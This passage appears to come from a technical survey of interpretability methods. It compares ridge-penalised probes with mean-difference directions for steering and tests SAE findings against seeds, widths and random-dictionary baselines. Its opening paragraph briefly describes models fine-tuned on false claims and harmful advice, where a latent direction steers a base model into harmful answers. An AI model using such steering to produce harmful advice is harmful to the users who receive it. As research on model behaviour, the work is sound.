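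Kassem and colleagues asked a base model whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a false claim from the fine-tuning data. The model correctly disagreed, but agreed when they steered it by adding the latent's direction. The corresponding latent from models fine-tuned on harmful advice also made the base model give harmful answers. They conclude that the base model already had this capability but didn't normally use it. The edit could instead have pushed the base model into a state it never reaches by itself. Either way, the layers after the edit could already turn this direction into the behavior before fine-tuning.

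## Fitting a probe and steering along its direction

A probe only has to predict a label, whereas an SAE or a crosscoder has to reconstruct whole activations. Many directions may predict the label about equally well, and the ridge penalty largely determines which one training returns. The penalty that gives the most accurate probe can give a direction with little effect on the model. Yet researchers often steer along an accurate probe's direction, assuming that a direction that detects a concept can also control it.

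### How the penalty turns the direction

Suppose a probe has to separate true statements from false ones. Let δ be the difference between the two classes' average activations, and let the covariance matrix Σ record how activations vary within each class. Many researchers steer along δ itself, which they call the mean difference. A standard probe direction is

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix and λ is the ridge penalty. The formula is easier to read along the principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose values are uncorrelated. The weight on component i is then

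wᵢ = δᵢ ÷ (σᵢ² + λ)

where σᵢ² is the variance along that component. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny variance produces a huge weight. A penalty much larger than all the variances makes the divisors nearly equal, so w turns toward δ.

For example, suppose there are two components with variances of 100 and 0.01, and δ = (2, 0.1). The last column gives the AUROC for normally distributed activations. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so chance is 0.5.

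| Penalty λ | Weights w | Cosine with δ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.02, 10) | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 1 | (0.0198, 0.0990) | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 100 | (0.0100, 0.0010) | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The classes are 2 units apart along the first component, with a standard deviation of 10 within each class. Along the second, they are only 0.1 units apart, but the standard deviation is also 0.1, so the second component predicts the label much better. A penalty of 1 is a poor compromise because the probe loses most of its accuracy and still points 76 degrees away from δ.

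### Why an accurate direction can have little effect

A probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the classes are relative to their spread, while an edit's effect depends on its length and on how strongly the model responds to each unit of it. Suppose the output rises by 0.5 per unit along either component. The typical difference between the classes then changes the output by 1 through the first component but by only 0.05 through the second. The probe compensates for the small difference in the second component with a weight of 10, but the model's later layers may not amplify it.

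The usual ways of choosing the edit's length add to the problem. A researcher might push the activation until the probe's score rises by the normal gap between the classes. This takes 2 units along the λ = 100 direction but only 0.1 units along the λ = 0 direction, because the λ = 0 probe's weights are so large. Pushing 2 units along the second component would move the activation 20 standard deviations, far outside anything the model normally produces.

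A low-variance direction could still affect the model's behavior, since the model could amplify a small signal just as the probe does. Only an intervention can show whether the direction has an effect.

### Regression probes with and without a penalty

In the example, both components carry real information about the label. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, study components that may carry none. Their probes predict a number rather than a class, and the weight on component i is

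wᵢ = cᵢ ÷ (σᵢ² + λ/n)

where cᵢ is the component's covariance with the target in a sample of n examples. Even if a component has no relation to the target, chance gives it a covariance of about σᵢσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. The table uses the values from their language model experiment, n = 8,000, λ = 10,000 and σ_f = 1.

| Standard deviation σᵢ | Covariance by chance | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty |
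|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the unrelated component with the smaller variance gets 1,000 times the other component's weight. The penalty nearly eliminates the larger weight and leaves the smaller one almost unchanged.

The researchers tested this on two models. The first was a small transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track the probability of each state, and the researchers could calculate these probabilities and the correct output exactly. They fitted probes to all possible sequences of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. They then steered the model toward chosen probabilities and compared its output with the correct one.

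The second was Llama-2-7B, with prompts such as "[name] was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. They fitted probes for the birth year to activations in layer 8. To test a direction, they took one person's activation and replaced its value along that direction with another person's. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should change to the other person's.

For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions by optimizing the results of such replacements rather than by predicting the target. For each ridge penalty, they tried about a dozen values and kept the one with the lowest intervention error.

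| Model and method | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Toy, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | – |
| Llama, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | – |

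The probes without a penalty predict best but have almost no effect on the output. On Llama, their intervention error is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Emneby and colleagues describe the tuned ridge probes as largely faithful. That description fits the toy model better than Llama, where the ridge probe removes 48% of the error and DAS removes 53%. The close match with DAS is still informative, because they fitted each ridge probe only to predict the target and used interventions only to choose among the probes.

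In the toy model, a single component with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. Variation that small could be mostly rounding error. On Llama, the weight was spread over many components, which might have affected the output together even if none did alone. The researchers therefore ran DAS within the space spanned by the 100 most heavily weighted components, which held about 35% of the squared weight, and found no direction that changed the output.

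Testing a probe on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held out 20% of the Llama prompts, the unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. But on held-out sequences for the toy model, the unpenalized probe still had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error, even though it was inert.

The edits along the unpenalized directions were also small. On Llama, values vary about 13 times as much along the ridge direction as along the unpenalized one, so replacing one person's value with another's typically moves the activation about 13 times as far along the ridge direction. The test shows that normal variation along the unpenalized direction has no effect, but not what a larger edit would do.

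### Varying only the penalty

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, calculated w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ for 13 values of λ, along with δ itself, and used each direction both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. They scaled the steering edits to have equal side effects, so directions with little natural variation did not get smaller edits.

They did this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words. They compared the effects at steering strengths that caused the same KL divergence on unrelated sentences.

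They express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. Raw values of λ are hard to compare across models because τ is about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the probe was most accurate near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best at much larger penalties, from 10τ to 316τ. The table gives the steering effect relative to the mean difference.

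| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

A simple formula explains most of this pattern. If only the part of the push along δ affects the concept, then

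relative effect ≈ (allowed length along w ÷ allowed length along δ) × cosine of w and δ

Near the probing optimum, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as one along δ, which was not enough to make up for the worse direction. Over all 14 directions, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher in every case. The formula underestimated the effects in Gemma, whose mean difference includes a large component that helps with neither detection nor steering.

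Sadeghi and Becker repeated the analysis at ten depths in each model and found the gap between the best penalty for probing and the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The gap remained when they used the same texts for probing and steering.

It is less clear whether an intermediate penalty steers more strongly than the mean difference. For sentiment, the researchers chose the best penalty on one half of the held-out data, and on the other half it steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. With matched texts, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, no penalty improved on the mean difference by the 10% they had required in advance, except in Gemma with matched texts. In that case, the penalty steered 1.87 times as strongly, mainly because the mean difference had become much weaker.

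The gap was smaller for a third concept, "unknown". The researchers steered the models toward it on trivia questions to try to turn wrong answers into "I don't know". Among wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, steering along the mean difference raised abstentions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering along the probe's direction raised them by 32, 28 and 18 points. Reusing a probe for steering thus weakens the effect a lot for some concepts and hardly at all for others.

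The two uses also differed when the researchers used linear maps to transfer directions from one model to another. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases it kept a smaller share than the probe did. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the neutral texts they were trained on.

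### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find that the most accurate direction isn't the best one for intervention, but they differ on how much worse it is. Emneby and colleagues' unpenalized probes had essentially no effect, while Sadeghi and Becker's most accurate truthfulness probes had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect. Sadeghi and Becker's probes already had a substantial penalty, and they steered along each direction until the side effect was equally large.

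Sadeghi and Becker also did not test a true unpenalized probe. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ had no inverse. In that case, as λ approaches zero, w approaches the part of δ outside the space in which each class's training examples vary.

The studies also report different results for very large penalties. For a two-class label, the covariance with the label points along δ, so a large enough penalty leads to the same kind of direction in both studies. Steering for truthfulness still worked well with such a penalty, but on Llama-2-7B the intervention error rose again once λ became too large.

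Sampling noise may explain that rise. One component of the Llama-2-7B activations had a variance of 25,570, or a standard deviation of 160. With 8,000 examples, chance alone gives such a component a covariance of about 1.8 with the target. The best ridge direction had a variance of 3.8, so its true covariance with the target can be at most 2.0. The best penalty was still small enough for the division by 25,570 to suppress the noisy component. With a much larger penalty, the division no longer suppresses it, and the noise can become as large as the signal. Noise therefore comes from high-variance directions when the penalty is too large and from low-variance directions when it is too small.

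### Accuracy as a guide to the penalty

Researchers usually choose the penalty that gives the best accuracy on validation data. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for logistic probes, which predict the probability of a class, and uses the resulting direction for steering. Across six models and six datasets, its probes averaged 86.6% accuracy at the best layer, 3.1 percentage points higher than with a fixed penalty and 4.0 points higher than with the mean difference.

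Tuning also made the directions more stable. The researchers repeatedly removed 20% of the training data, refitted the probe and compared the directions. The median cosine similarity was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 with a fixed penalty, though the mean difference was more stable on average than either. Their theory, which assumes normally distributed data, describes a fitted direction as a part of length s along the true direction and a noise part of length r perpendicular to it. The similarity between two independent fits is then about

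s² ÷ (s² + r²)

With s = 3 and r = 1, this is 0.9. But the "true direction" here is the one that determines the label, so even a perfectly stable probe may point along a direction the model doesn't use.

Gao and colleagues report a steering success rate of 100% for every dataset in their main test, but they count a success when the probe's own probability reaches a target. They set the length of each push to

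(target score − current score) ÷ ‖w‖

Adding one unit along the probe's direction raises its score by ‖w‖, so this formula always brings the score to the target, even if the model's text doesn't change. In a separate test, a language model judged 300 responses to prompts about movies. The tuned probe controlled sentiment better than another method of finding directions, with similar text quality. This result supports the method as a whole, but the test did not compare penalties.

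The method also rescales every entry of the activation to a standard deviation of 1 before fitting. If the two components in the earlier example are separate entries of the vector, rescaling makes their variances about equal, so the penalty no longer favors the first one. Converting the weights back to the original scale divides them by 10 and 0.1, and the cosine with δ stays near 0.05 however large the penalty is. In a real model, low-variance directions usually combine many entries, so rescaling probably weakens the penalty's protection but doesn't remove it.

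The choice between a probe and the mean difference sometimes hardly matters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions for compassion and honesty, using logistic probes with a fixed penalty.

| Model | Compassion: cosine | Honesty: cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.94 |
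| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.80 is about 37 degrees. Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower cosine to the greater overlap between honest and dishonest activations in Qwen, since a logistic probe turns away from the mean difference to separate overlapping classes. They suggest that logistic probes may be preferable when the classes overlap. That makes sense for deciding which tokens to steer, one of their uses for the probe. But Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest caution about steering along the probe's direction, because turning the direction to separate the classes better often weakened steering.

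Probes trained with very different penalties can also have almost the same accuracy. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Varying the penalty over a 10,000-fold range changed the AUROC by at most 0.8%. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any model, at any of the six strengths they tried.

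Roy and colleagues steered along a difference of class means, which doesn't depend on the probe's penalty, so this failure doesn't show that they chose the wrong penalty. They had also restricted the activations to the components that account for 95% of the variance. This removes most low-variance directions and may be why the penalty had so little effect on accuracy. The task was hard to solve by steering, since one push along a general "wrong answer" direction would have to produce a specific missing fact. They pushed only at a single layer and position, so other interventions might work better. Their result does show that validation accuracy may be unable to distinguish between penalties.

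### Why observed activations don't determine the effect of an edit

A larger dataset and a better statistical method might seem to solve the problem. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, they can't. Suppose a researcher has observed two activations, (0, 0) with output 0 and (1, 0) with output 1. All three of these formulas fit the observations exactly:

output = x₁

output = x₁ + 5x₂

output = x₁ − 5x₂

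Adding one unit along the second component changes the output by 0, 5 or −5, depending on which formula is right. Correlations, class averages and probe weights are the same under all three formulas, so we can't use them to determine even the sign of the effect.

The same holds whenever the average edit lies partly outside the space spanned by differences between observed activations, unless the researcher can rule out such formulas in advance. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so these differences spanned at most ten dimensions. Over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside them.

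Enough varied prompts can produce differences that cover every dimension, as the 8,000 prompts in the birth-year experiment could. The proof then no longer applies, but a direction with almost no variance is still almost unobserved. A researcher with access to the model can avoid this by calculating the gradient, which also covers directions missing from the observed differences.

### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

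Guo and colleagues also break down the difference between what a probe predicts for an edit and what the gradient predicts. Their probe is a regression of the model's output on the activation's value along one direction d. Let β be its slope. For an edit Δ along d with average size m, the two predictions are

ρ = mβ (probe)

α = average of Δ · ∇F (gradient)

and their difference is

ρ − α = s + c − e

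If the probe and the edit use the same token position, the three terms are

s = m(β − v · γ)

c = m(v − d) · γ

e = average of (Δ − md) · (∇F − γ)

Here γ is the average gradient, and v is the average change in the whole activation when its value along d rises by 1.

The term s is the Stein residual, which appears when a slope fitted across prompts differs from the model's local slope. The omitted-variable term c appears when other parts of the activation normally change together with d but the edit leaves them alone. The last term, e, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. It is zero for steering, where every prompt gets the same edit, but it can be large for ablation. The paper gives a small example of each:

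| Observed activations | Output | Edit | ρ | α | Nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | s = −2 |
| Two values that are always equal | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | c = 1 |
| 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | e = −0.5 |

The second row shows the basic danger of steering with a probe. The first value predicts the output perfectly because it always equals the second, but changing only the first has no effect on the output.

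The gradient prediction applies to small edits, so for a large edit it is not always closer to the true effect than the probe's prediction. In the third row, setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The average change is −0.5, exactly what the probe predicts.

### Testing both predictions with ablations

In language models, the gradient did far better. The table adds the probe's predictions to Guo and colleagues' test of the gradient on single-latent ablations.

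| Model | Gradient: correct sign | Probe: correct sign | Probe misses the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The last column is the share of ablations where the probe predicted almost no change but the gradient predicted a larger one. Nearly all of the latents in these ablations were never active on the prompt's last token, the only position the probe used, but the ablation also removed them at other positions. The researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong, which is one reason the probes scored below the 50% expected from guessing. In a further analysis, probes that averaged over positions missed far fewer effects but still overestimated their size.

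The errors in size were large. For steering along latents selected by a statistical importance test, the gradient's prediction was typically 3 to 5% as large as the probe's. When the researchers chose latents with large probe slopes and steered by small amounts, those slopes were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the real responses.

A ridge penalty would not correct the signs. With only one direction, it divides the same covariance by a larger number, which brings the slope closer to zero without changing its sign. A penalty strong enough to correct the typical size of the slopes would also shrink those that were already about right.

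The gradient also helps choose which latents to use. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers ranked the candidate latents by each measure and checked which latent had the largest response to steering at its maximum recorded strength. The gradient ranked that latent first in 16 cases, the importance test in 3 and the probe's slope in 1. In every model and task, sets of latents chosen by the gradient had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or the probe's slope.

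The same calculation could help choose a ridge penalty. For a small push along w, the predicted change in the output is proportional to w · γ, where γ is the average gradient. Once a researcher has γ, checking each penalty takes one dot product. The best few penalties still need steering runs at the intended strength, because predictions from the gradient are less reliable for large edits.

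## Checking whether a result belongs to the tool

Suppose ablating a latent makes the model less likely to give the right answer. Before concluding that the model uses the feature named in the latent's description, a researcher has to consider whether the dictionary produced the result. No single test is enough to determine this, because different fitting choices cause different errors.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
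|---|---|---|
| State the edit in the model's own units | Shrinkage and unequal multipliers | A direction that mixes features |
| Repeat with other seeds | Latents that depend on the random starting weights | Errors that every run makes |
| Repeat at other L0 levels and widths | Mixing, absorption and hedging | Errors that stay the same over the tested range |
| Repeat with other architectures | Effects of one penalty or activation rule | Effects of what the designs have in common |
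| Compare with random and matched controls | Effects that almost any dictionary or edit would produce | A direction that is better than random but still wrong |
| Use the gradient and intervene on the original model | Wrong predictions of sign or size, and circuit steps that the model doesn't perform | A wrong label for a real effect |
| Report what the error term carries | Parts of a feature or behavior outside the dictionary | A wrong division among the latents inside it |

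### Stating the edit in the model's units

A steering strength of "five times the latent's maximum" is meaningful only within one dictionary. If someone refits the SAE, readers can still interpret the added vector's length relative to the typical length of activations at that layer, its sign, the tokens that receive it and the KL divergence it causes.

Even with a multiplier of 1, steering edits can differ in size. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered by adding each latent's decoder vector once. In a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, the vector's length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change in the model's logits, so the vectors were not all the same length. This is surprising because He and colleagues rescaled the decoder directions in this family of dictionaries to length 1. Perhaps the software that loads them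 rescales them again.

The sign of the cosine similarity matters because a latent can point roughly opposite to the feature it matches. Bal matched latents to known features by the absolute value of the similarity, and the first version of the steering code assumed every match was positive. Adding the direction of a latent with a similarity of −0.9 would weaken the feature the experimenter meant to strengthen.

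Researchers should report both the length of an edit and its KL divergence. When Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of computing latent strengths in Llama, the effects on the answer differed by an average of 0.181 logits for edits of equal length and 0.021 logits for edits of equal KL divergence. Some of that closer agreement may come from the matching itself, because KL divergence includes the probabilities of the two answer words. When Zhang and colleagues left those words out of the calculation, matching still brought the effects closer together for "is" and "are", but moved them further apart for "himself" and "herself".

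### Comparing with a random dictionary

A matched-strength control tests whether any edit of the same size would have the same effect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a broader test of how well a largely random dictionary would do.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* first tested SAEs on artificial activations of 100 entries, built from 3,200 known features with about 20 present at a time. It gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. When some features were much more common than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three each recovered only 7 to 9%.

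Feature frequency partly reconciles these figures. The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, and the most common 9% account for about 59% of all occurrences in this dataset. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while learning almost no correct directions.

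Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

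The table gives scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing tests use one or five latents, and the editing test measures how well an edit changes one fact about a subject without changing others.

| Test | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
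| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In an interpretability test based on the latents' descriptions, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. Guessing would score 0.5. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The paper concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, but its main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline is best on every test. Across two models and three layers in total, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

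The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its latents can move partway toward features. A latent may point along 0.8r + 0.6f, where r is its random starting direction and f is a feature perpendicular to r. Its similarity to the feature is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma-2-2B. Requiring a similarity of 0.95 with the starting direction lowers the maximum similarity to f from 0.6 to about 0.31. With this stricter limit, the SAE still scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on one-latent probing.

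The editing scores also need a baseline. They average how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the fully frozen decoder achieves only about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement. In the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so the test could hardly distinguish between dictionaries.

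When a baseline matches a trained SAE on some test, a high score on that test is not evidence that the SAE found the model's own directions. The match also doesn't show that the SAE failed to find them, because a good and a bad dictionary can get the same score on an easy test. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

A researcher can apply this to an intervention claim by repeating the whole experiment with a frozen dictionary, including the search for a suitable latent. If a search through 70,000 random directions finds one that steers equally well, the original success is little evidence of what the dictionary learned in training. But a trained latent can easily beat this baseline and still combine two features.

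### Repeating with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP of Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7.

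By this rule, about 53% of latents were shared in an early version of the work, posted on the blog of the research group EleutherAI. The published paper gives 42% for SAEs of the same size on the same MLP. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher with only that other SAE might never have thought to test this concept.

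In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They matched latents between runs if their decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, but did not compare encoders. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

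The latents that rarely reappeared also had less effect on the model. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many to compensate. Removing them still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing stable latents did.

If a latent is missing from another dictionary, that dictionary may still capture the information it carries. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs occupied a similar region of activation space, though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. A researcher whose latent disappears should therefore also try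 removing the whole group of related latents.

Li's ablations in image models showed that a direction can reappear without having the same effect. Among matched latents with encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7, the ablation effect failed to carry over for 208 of 512 pairs in the worst setting and 226 of 2,016 in the best. These pairs pass a similarity threshold like Paulo and Belrose's, so a count of shared latents can overstate how many intervention results will carry over.

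But chance can't explain the successes. None of Li's 3,200 pairs per setting succeeded when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none of 4,608 pairs succeeded when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. Replacing the match with a weighted combination of the second SAE's latents helped only slightly, raising successes from 304 to 345 of 2,560 in the worst setting. So covering the same region of activation space is often not enough to reproduce the ablation of one latent.

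Li also found that pairs can be screened quickly by comparing the vectors that the two latents contribute at the edited layer, without running the rest of the model. This comparison correctly predicted success or failure for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In one setting, it added about 1% as much computing time per pair as measuring the output did. For one pair, though, the contributions were consistently similar but the effects on the output were not, so important edits still need the full test.

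### Changing the dictionary's size

Changing only the seed keeps L0 and width fixed, so it can't reveal errors that depend on them, such as absorption, hedging and mixing. If an effect grows or shrinks steadily as L0 or width changes, the researcher should report the trend along with the average.

Duan's study of side effects includes a test of width. Duan steered with 300 latents and measured two properties: stability, or how consistently an edit moved the logits in the same direction across texts, and collateral change, or how many latents in a later layer moved noticeably for a given effect on the logits. Duan then used a regression to predict these properties from statistics available before steering, such as how close a latent's decoder direction is to its neighbors. Duan used the predictions to select 25 "clean" and 25 "messy" latents from a held-out group, and steered with them on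 new text.

Duan ran the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B first with dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, then with dictionaries of about 128,000. The model, layers, texts and multiplier stayed the same.

| Result | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in rank correlation over a prediction from activation frequency | 0.451 | 0.420 |
| Gain over a prediction from activation strength | 0.386 | 0.266 |
| Collateral change, clean and messy latents | 0.209 and 0.281 (p = 0.0001) | 0.248 and 0.293 (p = 0.09) |
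| Stability, clean and messy latents | 0.220 and 0.212 (p = 0.28) | 0.260 and 0.222 (p = 0.08) |

These statistics help predict side effects at both dictionary widths, but using them to select latents significantly reduces collateral change only in the smaller dictionary. When Duan selected latents using only their direct effect on the logits, stability differed significantly in the larger dictionary but not in the smaller one.

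The evidence is too weak to conclude that width changed which side effects are predictable. The difference in collateral change was 0.072 in one dictionary and 0.046 in the other, and with 25 latents in each group, the gap between these differences could be due to chance. Duan also replaced the later-layer dictionary used to count collateral changes, so the measurement changed along with the latents. Keeping that dictionary fixed would separate the effect of changing the latents from the effect of changing the measurement.

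### Measuring the model and the error term

At least one check should depend as little as possible on fitting another dictionary. For small edits, the gradient is such a check, and Guo and colleagues found that it predicts the direction of the effect for most single-latent ablations. A circuit claim needs an intervention on the original model.

These tests show that an edit has an effect, but not which feature causes it. If a latent mixes two features, the gradient and the intervention can agree perfectly even when the latent is labeled with the wrong feature. Inputs that contain only one of the features can separate their effects.

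Bal's specificity measure helps here when the researcher knows which other features an edit might disturb. It divides the drop in the target feature by the average change in the others. A ratio near 1 means the ablation affects the target about as much as it affects the average other feature.

Researchers also need to measure the error term, because zero-ablating a latent can leave some of its direction there. If e is the error and dⱼ is the latent's direction, with length 1, the dot product e · dⱼ gives the amount left. Researchers who claim that a set of latents is sufficient for a behavior also need to report the result without the error term, and those who use an attribution graph need to report its replacement score.

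### Including the dictionary in the uncertainty

In this invented example, ablating a latent changes the log-odds of the correct answer by −0.40, with a standard error of 0.03 across prompts. When the researcher repeats the ablation with matching latents from other dictionaries, the effects have a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Claim | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of this latent in this dictionary | 0.03 | −0.40 ± 0.06 |
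| Effect of the feature in the model | √(0.03² + 0.15²) = 0.153 | −0.40 ± 0.30 |

The first interval runs from −0.46 to −0.34 and the second from −0.70 to −0.10. Both exclude zero, so the evidence still supports the direction of the effect, but its size is much less certain. Testing more prompts would barely narrow the second interval, because even an unlimited number would leave it at ±0.29.

Averaging over dictionaries reduces the uncertainty. If −0.40 is the average over five dictionaries tested on the same prompts, the standard error falls to √(0.03² + 0.15² ÷ 5), or 0.073, and the interval narrows to ±0.14. This assumes that the standard deviation of 0.15 is exact. If it is estimated from only five dictionaries, an interval of about ±0.20 is more realistic.

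This calculation treats the dictionaries as random draws from a larger group that the researcher has to define, such as TopK SAEs with an L0 between 50 and 200. If the effect is −0.60 in every dictionary with an L0 below 100 and −0.20 in all the others, reporting the two results separately is more informative than averaging them. Leaving out dictionaries with no matching latent can make the interval too narrow.

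The interval also doesn't cover errors that all the dictionaries share. If each dictionary underestimates the feature's strength by a quarter, every ablation is a quarter too small, and the measured effects can be close to each other but wrong.

### When a failed repetition counts

A bad dictionary can fail to reproduce a real result. If nearly all the latents in an SAE with an L0 of 5 mix features, its lack of a matching latent is not a good reason to reject a finding from a better SAE. Including many bad dictionaries would also widen the interval without adding much information about the model.

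But a researcher who calls a dictionary bad only after it fails to reproduce a result can defend any result. Researchers should choose the standards for including a dictionary before comparing results, and those standards should not depend on the effect under study. They could include a minimum L0, a limit on reconstruction error and a maximum share of inactive latents. These standards can exclude clearly unsuitable dictionaries, but the artificial-data results show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct directions.

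Researchers can often test a specific explanation for a failure. For example, if a more specific latent has absorbed the missing feature, ablating that latent should produce the expected effect. If it doesn't, the explanation has also failed, and the disagreement should count against the original claim.

How much a failure matters also depends on the claim. A well-controlled experiment on the model is enough to support "adding this vector makes the model mention Spain", and the vector's absence from other dictionaries doesn't refute it. "This latent is the model's unit for Spain" and "the model doesn't use this feature" are much harder to defend when the result differs with another reasonable dictionary.

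### When agreement reflects a shared bias

Agreement between dictionaries is weak evidence if the same fitting choice could have produced the same error in each. Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionary designs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. In the table, "stable" latents reappear in at least 95% of other runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
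|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
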